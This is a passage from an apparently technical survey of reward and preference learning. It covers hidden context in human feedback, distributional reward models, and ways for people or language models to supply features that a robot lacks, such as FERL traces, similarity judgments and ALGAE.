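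Pooling is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from pooled comparisons, because someone who slightly prefers an option and someone who desperately needs it give the same answer.

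That proof assumes each person always picks the option she prefers. Some randomness in people's answers helps, because a strong preference then produces more consistent choices than a weak one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the loss when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people follow the Boltzmann model. At β = 1, the best option's average utility is at most about 1.17 times that of the Borda winner. At β = 5, when choices are much less random, the bound rises to about 6.4.

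These results assume that every option can have its own score. In that case, if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets a higher learned reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so training may get a unanimous preference wrong in order to fit other comparisons better.

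### Learning a range of scores

A single score can't show whether an option is mediocre to everyone or loved by half the raters and hated by the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train models to predict a distribution of scores for each option, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, each option has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = F((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

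where F is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. Suppose A averages 1 and B averages 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If A's is 3, A wins only 63% of the time. Divisive options lose fairly often to poor ones and sometimes beat excellent ones, and this pattern allows the model to learn σ from ordinary comparisons.

They summarise the effect of hidden context with a number called r²:

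r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average of σ²)

A value near 1 means that the options explain nearly all the variation in scores, while a lower value means that hidden context explains more of it.

To test this, they used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. r² was 0.89 with only the helpfulness data and 0.77 with only the harmlessness data. When they combined the two without labeling which was which, r² fell to 0.53. The drop showed that the model was missing some information, but it isn't enough to identify what was missing.

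The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version learned a probability for each of several score levels. It preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of the prompts when the researchers used its average score, but for 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of each response's distribution. This more cautious method gave lower ratings to responses that were helpful but harmful, because their scores were widely spread. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

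Disagreements that arise naturally are harder to detect than those created by combining two known datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Simple errors explained only a minority of the cases. More often, people disagreed about how long or detailed a response should be, or the request was ambiguous. A reward model has access to a response's length, so in many of these cases the response's features were adequate and the missing information was about the rater.

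Zhang and colleagues then tested how well reward models could pick out the divisive pairs, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard models scored slightly below 0.5. The original method with averages and standard deviations scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, but was much worse than standard models at predicting which response people preferred. A revised version, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, scored 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted preferences as well as the standard models did. A model that learned the full distribution of raters' scores from 1 to 5 did best, at 0.65. A developer who relied on any of these models would still miss many disagreements.

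### Separating disagreement from noise

Even a perfect estimate of the spread wouldn't reveal its cause. Suppose anonymous raters split evenly when asked which of two responses they prefer. They may form two camps with firm, opposing views, they may all be answering erratically, or they may have no preference but be required to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous answers to that question can distinguish these cases, however many answers there are. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer might personalise the reward for the two camps, average out the noise, or ask a better question if nobody has a preference.

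Asking the same people again separates the first two cases. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average answer, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. They show that

τ = 2 × (rate at which two different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with herself)

If different people disagree 50% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. If both rates are 50%, τ is 0 and there are no lasting camps. A "no preference" button reveals the third case directly. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her underlying preference, so if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, τ will be too high. So far, the evidence for the method comes from proofs and simulated data.

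Linking different answers from the same person can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person, but not one, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. If the relevant context is recorded, the model can also use it directly. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgments about allocating humanitarian aid, learns several sets of weights and combines them according to recorded facts about the context. Personalised reward models take a similar approach with individual users.

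All of this assumes that people have stable preferences to find. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or had formed on the spot. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend repeating questions over time, changing the wording without changing the meaning, and varying the order of the options. Two conflicting answers could reflect either a change of mind or a random response. Repeating the question further can distinguish the two, because someone who has changed her mind should keep giving the new answer.

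When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because removing raters also changes whose values count. Consistent raters also may not be answering the intended question. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass repeat tests but keep disagreeing with each other. Someone has to ask them what they think the word means to discover this.

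## How can a person teach a feature the learner lacks?

Once the cup robot has detected that its features don't explain the user's pushes, someone still has to supply the missing feature. The user could rate how close the cup is to her in thousands of arm positions, but that would take too long, and people are unreliable at giving such ratings. She could also demonstrate the whole task and let a neural network find the feature, but she would have to do this many times, because a handful of demonstrations fits too many explanations. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) proposes that she instead move the arm in a way that shows only the missing feature. The method, FERL, learns the feature from these movements and then learns how much weight to give it.

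### Showing a feature with the arm

When a push produces low situational confidence, the robot asks the user to teach it a new feature. She has just corrected the robot, so she presumably knows what she was trying to correct.

A person can teach the robot a missing feature by giving it feature traces, which are sequences of states along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a person, she holds the gripper right in front of her face, where closeness is highest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. She does this in several directions, moving it farther away in front of her than to the sides because the cup bothers her more there. The traces should vary, because ten copies of one trace would teach the robot no more than a single copy.

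A trace puts states in order without attaching a number to any of them. A neural network φ takes the raw state as input and outputs a feature value, and the software compares its outputs for pairs of states. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, with feature values in place of rewards:

P(s > s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(s′) − φ(s)))

This is the network's probability that the feature is stronger in s than in s′. The order loss covers every pair in which s comes before s′ in the same trace:

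L_order = − sum of log P(s > s′)

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network values the earlier state 1 higher than the later one, and 1.31 if it values the earlier state 1 lower. Because the formula uses probabilities, a trace can still be useful if the user's hand wobbles and briefly moves back towards her face.

The order loss leaves one thing open. The network could rank the states within each trace perfectly and still give one trace's starting point a value of 10 and another's a value of 3. FERL assumes that all traces start where the feature is at its strongest and end where it is at its weakest, so a further loss pulls the starting points towards a common value and does the same for the end points:

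L_match = − sum of [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The loss for each matched pair is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal and both probabilities are one half. A gap of 1 between the values raises the loss to 1.63. Training minimises L_order + λ·L_match, where λ balances the two losses. After training, the software rescales the feature to a standard range so that its weight is comparable with those of the other features.

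Traces are efficient because a few movements produce a lot of training data. A trace of m states contains m(m − 1)/2 ordered pairs. In the 2022 version of the work, Bobu and colleagues report an average of 31 states per trace, which gives 465 pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 45 matched pairs of starting points and 45 of end points. The ordered pairs provide much less information than answers to 4,650 separate questions about unrelated states, because the 30 pairs of neighbouring states in each trace imply all the others.

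The matched pairs are so few that they could have too little effect on training, leaving the traces with different start and end values. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues included each matched pair five extra times and multiplied its loss by ten.

Some features don't fit the assumption about endpoints. For example, to teach a robot to avoid the space between two objects, and to avoid the space above either of them even more strongly, the user needs traces that start partway up the feature's range. She can tell the robot that a trace starts or ends at a given point, such as 30% of the range. She has to give numbers, but only for the ends of a few traces.

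### Returning to the original push

The robot adds the new feature to its set with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain. Suppose that push changed route C from the first section into route A, which differs only in staying away from her face. If the robot has learned the new feature correctly, it computes that the push reduced total closeness to a person from 1.8 to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight becomes 0.1 × (0 − 1.8) = −0.18, and the robot prefers route A.

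In practice, Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. Right after teaching, the feature that changed most is the new one. The robot then plans a new route with the updated reward.

The same traces also work without a push to start the process. In the 2022 paper's offline version, an engineer or a user setting up a robot from scratch can teach every feature in turn and then give a few demonstrations of the whole task. Ordinary IRL learns the weights from those demonstrations.

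### What people managed to teach

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm worked, guide a real robot arm with seven joints. The expert taught six features: height above the table, the tilt of a coffee cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop that was in a new place during testing, closeness to a person, and the rule about two objects. The researchers then compared each learned feature with the correct formula in 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

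The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network (F(1,113) = 372.0, p < 0.0001), and they generally shrank with more traces. Four traces were enough for height and for the laptop in its usual place. The rule about two objects was the hardest. With ten traces, the network learned roughly where the objects were but missed the finer structure.

Twelve people who had never used the method then taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out a study with the real one. After practising on one feature and seeing how they had done, each person gave ten traces each for height, the laptop and closeness to a person. The features they taught had far smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of an expert using the same simulator (p = 0.0964), but with 12 people that is weak evidence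 that novices teach as well as experts. Several participants said they knew which movements they wanted to make but struggled to make them with the mouse.

A learned feature is useful only if it leads to a better reward, so Bobu and colleagues also compared FERL with deep IRL trained on demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the robot had the cup's tilt and one relevant feature but lacked a second relevant feature, which was height, closeness to a laptop or closeness to a person. The true reward weighted the two relevant features equally and gave tilt no weight. FERL got up to ten traces plus corrections. Deep IRL got the known features as inputs and up to ten demonstrations, which contained about twice as many states as the traces.

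In a separate set of tests, the robot had no features at all and had to learn a reward that depended on one, two or three of them. The researchers scaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and measured its mean squared error over the 10,000 test states:

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Reward error compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Lower (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) |
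| One missing feature | 12 novices, simulator | Lower (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001) |
| The whole reward | Expert, real arm | Lower (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001) |
| The whole reward | 12 novices, simulator | No significant difference |

With one feature missing, FERL's reward was closer than deep IRL's to the true reward at every amount of data, and it kept improving with more traces. Deep IRL showed no such trend, and its results depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. Routes the robot planned with FERL's reward also scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001). Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that deep IRL might do as well with much more data, though this would require more work from the person.

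They suggest three reasons for the advantage. A demonstration has to teach both what matters and how to trade it off, while a trace deals with a single property. Traces also visit states that a good demonstration avoids, such as having the cup in front of the user's face. Finally, a trace ranks all its states, whereas a demonstration gives evidence only about the reward of the whole route.

The results for a whole reward are weaker. When the reward depended only on height, deep IRL eventually learned it well, and its routes were as good as FERL's. When novices taught all the features, their errors seem to have combined, and FERL's advantage disappeared. That comparison favored deep IRL, because an expert using the real arm provided its demonstrations. Still, the evidence that ordinary users can teach features that improve a reward covers only the case where a single feature is missing, and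 even then an expert supplied the corrections that set the weight.

### Where traces fall short

The network has to learn which of its inputs the feature depends on, and a few traces are often not enough to determine this. A complete description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of which carried the same information in different forms, and with so little data the networks often relied on the wrong ones. Even after the list was cut to 36 numbers, training on positions and orientations together was hard, so for the main results each network received only one of the two. When given just the nine coordinates that mattered, the network did learn the fine structure of the rule about two objects.

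When nobody tells the robot which inputs matter, it can use half of the traces to train one network on positions and another on orientations, then keep the network that better predicts the other half. Bobu and colleagues found that this picked the right inputs about 85% of the time and produced worse features when it didn't. It seems simpler for the robot to ask the user whether she cares about the gripper's position or its tilt.

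Asking wouldn't help if the user gave every trace from the same chair, because closeness to the chair would fit the traces equally well. The expert had to record traces with the laptop in several places, and collected 40 instead of 20, because the laptop stood somewhere new during testing. None of the six features was tested with the person somewhere new.

Cameras and depth sensors make the problem harder because they produce far more than 97 numbers. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) describes a way to limit the person's work. The robot first learns the concept in a simulator, where it can read a short description of the scene, such as the exact positions of objects. This should take relatively few labelled examples from the person. The resulting model then labels as many simulated sensor readings as are needed to train a second network, which uses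 only the sensor data. The concept must depend on facts that the simulator can look up, so the approach would suit "close to a person" better than "makes me nervous".

Vague concerns are also hard to teach with traces. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to show it. A strict limit, such as never crossing the edge of the table, is also awkward to trace because the feature jumps from one value to another instead of declining gradually.

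The study didn't test whether people can identify a missing feature, because the researchers told participants what to teach. Eleven of the 12 participants were men, all were between 18 and 30, and all had a technical background. Someone correcting a robot at home would have to realise that it needs a new feature, decide what the feature is and then think of informative movements. People may find the movements easier with a real robot arm than with a mouse, but the other steps would be no easier.

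### Does the user know what the robot is missing?

People tend to overestimate what a robot has learned when it lacks a feature. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. One group taught a learner that, unknown to them, had no feature for shape. It could never learn the rule for the outer ring, but its teachers greatly overrated its understanding of that rule.

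Each person then taught again, and this time the character moved towards the bin it expected the teacher to choose. The teachers' estimates of what it had learned became much more accurate (p < 0.0001). The teachers also gave more examples, because they kept trying to teach the outer-ring rule until they realised it was impossible. The learner performed worse with feedback than without it, probably because it had to explain the extra examples with the features it had.

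The cup robot could give similar feedback by showing its planned route before each attempt. If the route still passes her face after five corrections, the user can see that a sixth is unlikely to help. The signal has to be obvious, though. When Huang and colleagues had a real robot look towards the bin it expected, only nine of 17 people understood what the look meant. (That test used a learner with a misleading starting belief and no missing features.)

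### Which feature should she teach first?

A learner may lack several features, and each one takes time to teach. Haug and colleagues suggest teaching the feature that most reduces teaching risk, their measure of how much of the true reward the learner cannot represent.

The earlier weights were 0.48 for travelling low, 0.36 for distance from the laptop and 0.80 for distance from the person. If the robot has only the laptop feature, the hidden part of the reward has length √(0.48² + 0.80²), so the risk is 0.93. Teaching the person feature would reduce the risk to 0.48, while teaching height would reduce it only to 0.80, so she should start with the person feature.

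Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, repeats this choice in rounds. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner then trains a new policy to match the feature totals in the teacher's demonstrations. The teacher can choose only from a fixed list, which might reflect the cost of sensors or, when the learner is a human, the need for features that make sense to people. Without that restriction, the teacher could reduce the risk to zero in one step by teaching the true reward as a feature.

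When each candidate measures one property on the same scale, the algorithm picks the missing property with the largest weight. Candidates that blend properties can change this ranking. For example, adding a sensor that reports 0.6 × lowness + 0.8 × distance from the person would reduce the risk from 0.93 to about 0.10. This is a larger reduction than either property alone would give, because the blend is close to the combination she cares about.

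Haug and colleagues tested TRGREEDY in 100 simulated grid worlds, each with 100 true features and a random set of 70 that the teacher could add. The learner did significantly better with TRGREEDY than when the teacher added features at random. Another method, PERFGREEDY, simulated the learner's training with every remaining candidate feature and picked the one that gave the best performance. It did slightly better than TRGREEDY but took far longer to run, and it required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

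In a smaller grid, where a few cells had large rewards or penalties and the rest had almost none, TRGREEDY usually started with the features for those few cells, as a sensible teacher would.

TRGREEDY needs the true weights, which nobody has outside a simulation. The user can still roughly follow its rule by teaching the missing property she cares about most. But the rule ignores how much a property varies between the available routes. If she is hardly ever in the kitchen when the robot carries cups, the robot loses little by having no person feature, even though the risk is high. PERFGREEDY would account for this because it tests each feature in the actual environment. Neither method considers how hard a feature is to teach, and a user might reasonably start with an easy one.

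### Learning features from similarity

A user who can't name the missing feature may still notice that two trajectories feel different. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgments to learn all the features together. The robot shows her three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. If two keep the cup away from her face and the third brings it close, she may group the first two even though the arm moves differently in each.

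A network turns each trajectory into an embedding. Let d be the squared distance between two embeddings, let P and Q be the trajectories she grouped together, and let N be the odd one out. The loss for her answer is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. The loss is zero once N is further from both P and Q than they are from each other, by at least α. If d(P, Q) is 1, both distances to N are 1.5 and α is 1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and training will pull P and Q together and push N away. Afterwards, the robot learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using the embedding as its input.

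A person's judgments of similarity don't depend on what she wants that day. If she doesn't mind the cup passing over the laptop, the learner can't learn that feature from her preferences, but she can still see that one route crosses the laptop and another doesn't. Several people with different preferences can therefore contribute similarity judgments to the same embedding.

The method needs many similarity answers. In a simulated arm task with four relevant features, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 1,000 similarity answers, the embedding predicted the true features better than embeddings learned from 1,000 preference answers or without human input, and it led to more accurate rewards. With 100 answers, it gave no advantage. A random, untrained embedding often did better than one trained on preferences, because the preference-trained networks had learned features that happened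 to correlate with the answers.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, where the only features were height and distance from a laptop. An embedding learned from their pooled answers predicted these features about twice as well as a random embedding (p < 0.0001). It also improved predictions of a person's preferences (p = 0.025), even when the researchers left out that person's similarity answers (p = 0.043). The benefit was much smaller than in the earlier simulations.

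The questions were difficult partly because people had to weigh one feature against another. If P and Q match in height while Q and N match in laptop distance, the user's answer may depend on which feature she cares about more. Some people also judged similarity differently from different camera angles. As with the traces, the participants were mostly technical, and the researchers had told them which features to think about. The study therefore left largely untested the main attraction of similarity questions, which is that people needn't name the features.

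### Labelling examples of one's own concept

If the user has a word for what she wants, she can teach the learner that concept by labelling examples. Soni, Thakur and colleagues built PRESCA (*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, 2022), a system that keeps a vocabulary of concepts, each either true or false in a given state. When a user's preference involves a concept that isn't in the vocabulary, the system learns it and keeps it for later users.

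In PRESCA, the person says how the new concept relates causally to one the learner already knows. Suppose a robot can already recognise when someone has taken a cup from it. Someone has to be within reach just before that happens, so the moments before a handover are likely examples of "person within reach". Without such a relation, the person could label random states, but would mostly answer no because most concepts are rarely true.

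The system lets the agent act at random until a known concept switches from false to true, and takes the state just before the switch as a likely example of the concept being taught. It finds more examples by making short random moves from that state, since a concept that is true in one state is usually true in nearby ones. Most of the negative examples are random states. The user labels all these states, and the system trains a classifier on her labels. If she wants the agent to avoid the concept, the system then adds a large penalty to the reward for any state in which the concept is true.

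Soni and colleagues tested this in a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent had to deliver a ladder, and the user wanted it to stay out of a storage area. The system had no concept for "in the storage area", but it could detect when the agent was carrying a broken ladder, which was available only there. After 303 labels, the agent completed the task on all ten maps without entering the storage area. An agent trained on the original reward entered it every time.

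When the known concept was further removed, the system also had to learn the concepts in between. This raised the number of labels to about 380, plus 15 or 30 pictures on which the user drew a box around the relevant part. The software used the boxes to label similar pictures automatically. Without the boxes, the system needed 527 labels with one concept in between and 689 with two.

A simulated user answered every question correctly, so the study shows that the procedure can work but not that people would put up with 300 questions. A yes-or-no concept is also cruder than a feature trace. It suits a forbidden room well, but a user who wants the cup as far away as practical would need several concepts for different distances.

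### Asking about features directly

A robot can also ask which feature was responsible for a choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to ordinary comparisons. These questions are useful when the feature is already in the set, because one answer can rule out many explanations. But if the cup robot asked whether the user chose route A for its height or its distance from the laptop, she could only reply "neither". The robot could then infer that a feature is missing, but it would still need an example, a sensor or a formula to compute it.

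The methods therefore suit different situations:

| Input | What the person does | What she needs to know | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Moves the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak | Which feature is missing and how to vary it | Raw inputs that capture the feature |
| Similarity judgments | Picks the two most alike of three trajectories | Nothing about individual features | Raw inputs that capture the feature, and hundreds of answers |
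| Labelled examples | Says whether a concept applies in each state | A clear concept and its causal link to a known one | Raw inputs that capture the concept, and hundreds of labels |
| Questions about features | Says which feature explains her choice | Her own reason | A feature set that already includes it |

For a home robot whose arm the user can move, traces seem the most practical way to add a single feature, such as closeness to a person. The numbers of answers in the table aren't directly comparable, because a trace takes more effort than a yes or no and the studies used different tasks. None of these studies compared the methods on the same people.

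### Setting the new feature's weight

Once the robot has the new feature, one push gives only a little evidence about the feature's weight, so the feature is now underspecified rather than missing. The targeted demonstrations and questions that Merker and colleagues developed could help then. Their October 2026 paper allows learned features among the candidates, so a feature taught with traces could be one of them.

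*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, also from October 2026, makes this division of labour explicit. Its system alternates between revising the feature set from the person's words, with the weights fixed, and estimating the weights from demonstrations, with the features fixed. The reasoning, which resembles FERL's, is that words are good for identifying what matters and demonstrations are better for showing how much.

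However the robot learns the feature, it should check it before relying on it. Bobu and colleagues suggest recalculating β for the original push with the new feature included. If β stays low, the user may have taught the feature badly, or something else may be missing. They also suggest showing her the learned feature, or the behaviour it produces, and letting her decide whether to keep it. Even if β is high, the robot may have learned to avoid her chair instead of her. Showing her the route it would plan if she sat somewhere else would reveal that mistake, and a few traces from the new seat could correct it.

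## Can language models supply the missing features?

Every teaching method in the last section requires the user to move the arm, label states or answer hundreds of questions. Yet most people who saw a robot swing a full coffee cup past someone's face could immediately say what was wrong. Language models, trained on a vast amount of human writing, can often identify the same problem, so researchers have begun using them to propose the features a robot lacks.

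### From a name to a number

A language model can propose features from a task description alone. For "carry coffee to the table", it might list the cup's tilt, its distance from electronics and its distance from people. Merker and colleagues' software uses a language model to discard irrelevant candidate features, and can also use one to propose candidates from the task description. But a task description contains no evidence about the particular user. The model has such evidence if the user complains that the cup came too close to her face, or if it can compare a route she demonstrated with one the robot planned.

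The robot can't use a feature name until its software can compute a value for it. For "distance from the person", the language model can write a few lines of code that compare the person's coordinates with the cup's. If the robot doesn't have these coordinates, a perception model must first find the person in a camera image. Some names, such as "looks careless", have no obvious formula, but the software can prompt the language model to judge which of two routes looks more careless.

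The robot's sensors still limit which features a language model can supply. The model might name the missing feature correctly and write perfect code for it, but if the feature depends on where people are and the robot doesn't track them, the code would have no positions to read.

### Finding a feature by contrast

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, developed a method called ALGAE that needs only demonstrations and a description of the task. It looks for the features φ and weights w that are jointly most probable given a demonstration. Nobody can search through every possible feature, so ALGAE alternates between proposing features and fitting weights. For the cup robot, it would work like this:

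1. The robot plans the best route under its current reward, and this route passes the user's face.
2. The software shows a language model this route, the user's demonstration, a description of the scene and the features it already has. It asks for one new feature that explains why the demonstration was better.
3. The language model writes code to compute the feature, and the software adds it to the set.
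4. Maximum entropy IRL fits new weights, and the robot plans again. If the new route is close enough to the demonstration, the process stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

The contrast helps because the planned route already reflects everything the current reward can express, so any remaining difference from the demonstration is a clue to what is missing. Several features may explain that difference. If the user always sits in the same chair, for example, the demonstration may be keeping the cup away from either the person or the chair. A language model will probably choose the person, since people rarely worry about a cup passing near a chair. But if the chair is an antique that the user is protecting, this common-sense answer is wrong. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the user wants.

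They tested it with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In each test the robot lacked a feature that the demonstrations respected. After training, the researchers moved the goal or the relevant object and scored the robot's route from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In three small grid worlds, ALGAE scored at least 0.99. Two simpler methods, in which the language model saw no demonstrations when it proposed features, scored between 0.72 and 0.90. The results were more mixed for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. These are the scores after the relevant object had moved:

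| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists features, IRL sets weights | Model sets features and weights | Reward learned from raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Angle of cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Closeness to a person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

A route chosen at random scored between 0.34 and 0.38. ALGAE's advantage is large for the laptop but disappears for the person, which is the feature the cup robot needs. When the goal moved instead, ALGAE scored 0.66 on the person task and the model that set its own weights scored 0.67. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE did better on all the features, but these scores don't support that. The smaller gaps are also uncertain because each score comes from three random seeds.

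The task was easier than finding a missing feature in a real kitchen. The prompt for the arm listed only two objects, a person and a laptop. It also included a note that the cup was fragile and might slip, and a request for a feature based on visible objects. The stopping rule compared the two routes on the true features, which no real robot would have. In a home, the user could decide whether the new route was good enough, or the robot could check whether its situational confidence had risen.

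ALGAE worked better than the language model alone in cluttered rooms. On Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, people gave three demonstrations of each task, such as holding a watering can at the right height above a plant. The language model alone tended to include the robot's position relative to every object in the room. ALGAE adds one feature at a time and stops when the robot's behaviour matches the demonstrations. Its advantage over the language model alone was larger on Spot than in simulation. When two features were missing, the reward ALGAE learned improved over successive rounds.

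### Asking people for their reasons

ALGAE infers the user's reason from her behaviour. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people for their reasons directly. In their mushroom-picking task, a person says which of two mushrooms she prefers, which is better on each feature, such as colour or shape, and which features decided her choice.

The method assumes that any feature she doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. If she picks a light green mushroom over a heavy red one because of its colour, she should still pick the green one if the two swapped weights. The software therefore adds the swapped pair to the training data with the same answer. Each mushroom has six features, so an answer that names only one can produce up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons.

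Asking for reasons along with comparisons produced more accurate rewards than the same number of ordinary comparisons, both with simulated users and with 36 real ones, especially when only one feature mattered. People who gave reasons weren't significantly slower or more frustrated than people who only compared mushrooms, but with groups of 12, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers told participants how to score the mushrooms, so the study didn't test whether people can identify their own reasons.

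In a second task, GPT-4 read people's descriptions of the flights they wanted and marked which of eight known features each description mentioned. Like the feature questions in the last section, this method can't add a missing feature. It can also fail when the cup user leaves out something she cares about. She might mention only the laptop because it is the obvious reason, though she also cares about height, and the swapped comparisons would then teach the robot to ignore height. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values in the pair she saw.

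People also struggle to explain why a robot failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when fetching a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. The software then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as she did, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one. She watches the robot succeed in this altered scene, called a counterfactual, and says whether the mug's material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software copies her demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the robot on the copies.

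In a pilot study without counterfactuals, none of five people identified the relevant concepts better than chance. In the main study, 20 people were significantly more accurate with counterfactuals than after seeing only the failure (p < 0.001 in each of three simulated environments). This method explains what the robot responds to, whereas ALGAE is meant to explain what the user responds to. The counterfactual method searches a fixed list of visual concepts, such as colour and shape, so it can't reveal a cause outside that list. It also needs software that can edit each concept.

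### Revising the list as well as extending it

ALGAE only adds features, so over months of use its list would fill up with old and overly narrow ones. A robot that has learned to avoid a laptop, for example, won't necessarily avoid a phone. FLEX, the system that uses a person's words to detect missing features, can also broaden "distance from the laptop" to "distance from electronics" and remove features that no longer seem relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE 0.59 when a feature only needed broadening. When features had to be added, broadened and removed, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. Over five corrections to a simulated arm, FLEX kept doing well in earlier situations, while ALGAE got worse as features accumulated.

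Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035) and for understanding their intent (p = 0.006). The researchers had chosen the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model would predict all of them.

Broadening a feature requires a guess about how far the preference extends. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to pack a paintbrush. The robot should also pack modelling clay if she is packing art supplies, but not if she is packing painting supplies. Their system has a language model infer the intent by contrasting preferred and rejected behaviour, then match each new object to a training object that served the same purpose. In tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, it predicted preferences better than methods that matched objects by appearance or name.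 The inferred intent could still be too broad or too narrow in unpredictable ways, and the system doesn't ask the user when it is unsure.

Language models can also help without naming a feature. The networks trained on feature traces in the last section often relied on the wrong numbers in the robot's raw state. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model mark which numbers in the state are relevant to the user's instruction. In simulation, this worked as well as or better than simply giving the instruction to the reward network, which tended to overfit to accidental patterns.

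At the other extreme, the language model can write the entire reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts with several reward programs that a language model wrote after reading demonstrations, with no description of the task. It finds states that a program scores incorrectly, asks the model to fix the code, and keeps the best versions. With eight expert demonstrations per task in a simulated maze, agents trained on the resulting rewards matched or beat agents trained on the true reward in eight of the nine individual tasks in the main comparison. In the ninth, finding a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. The learned rewards separated expert states from other states perfectly on every maze task, so, as with Tien and colleagues' networks, high accuracy did not guarantee good behaviour.

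A person can at least read such a program and look for mistakes. The approach scales poorly when states contain very many numbers, and Sapora and colleagues consider neural networks better suited to raw images.

### Do the proposed features match the ones people use?

None of these studies measures how many of a real user's reasons appear on a language model's list. The closest test used reasons that researchers had planted. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) created 200 cover letters for a security engineering job. The letters varied in 16 relevant features, such as years of experience and school prestige. When a language model read all the letters together, or several copies each read a sample, the resulting lists omitted some of these features and combined others.

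Arnaudo and colleagues got better results by having a language model compare two letters at a time and say how they differed. The software grouped these remarks into features and used a statistical model to score every letter on each one. If two letters' scores on a feature differ by Δ, the probability that the language model mentions the feature is

P(mention) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)))

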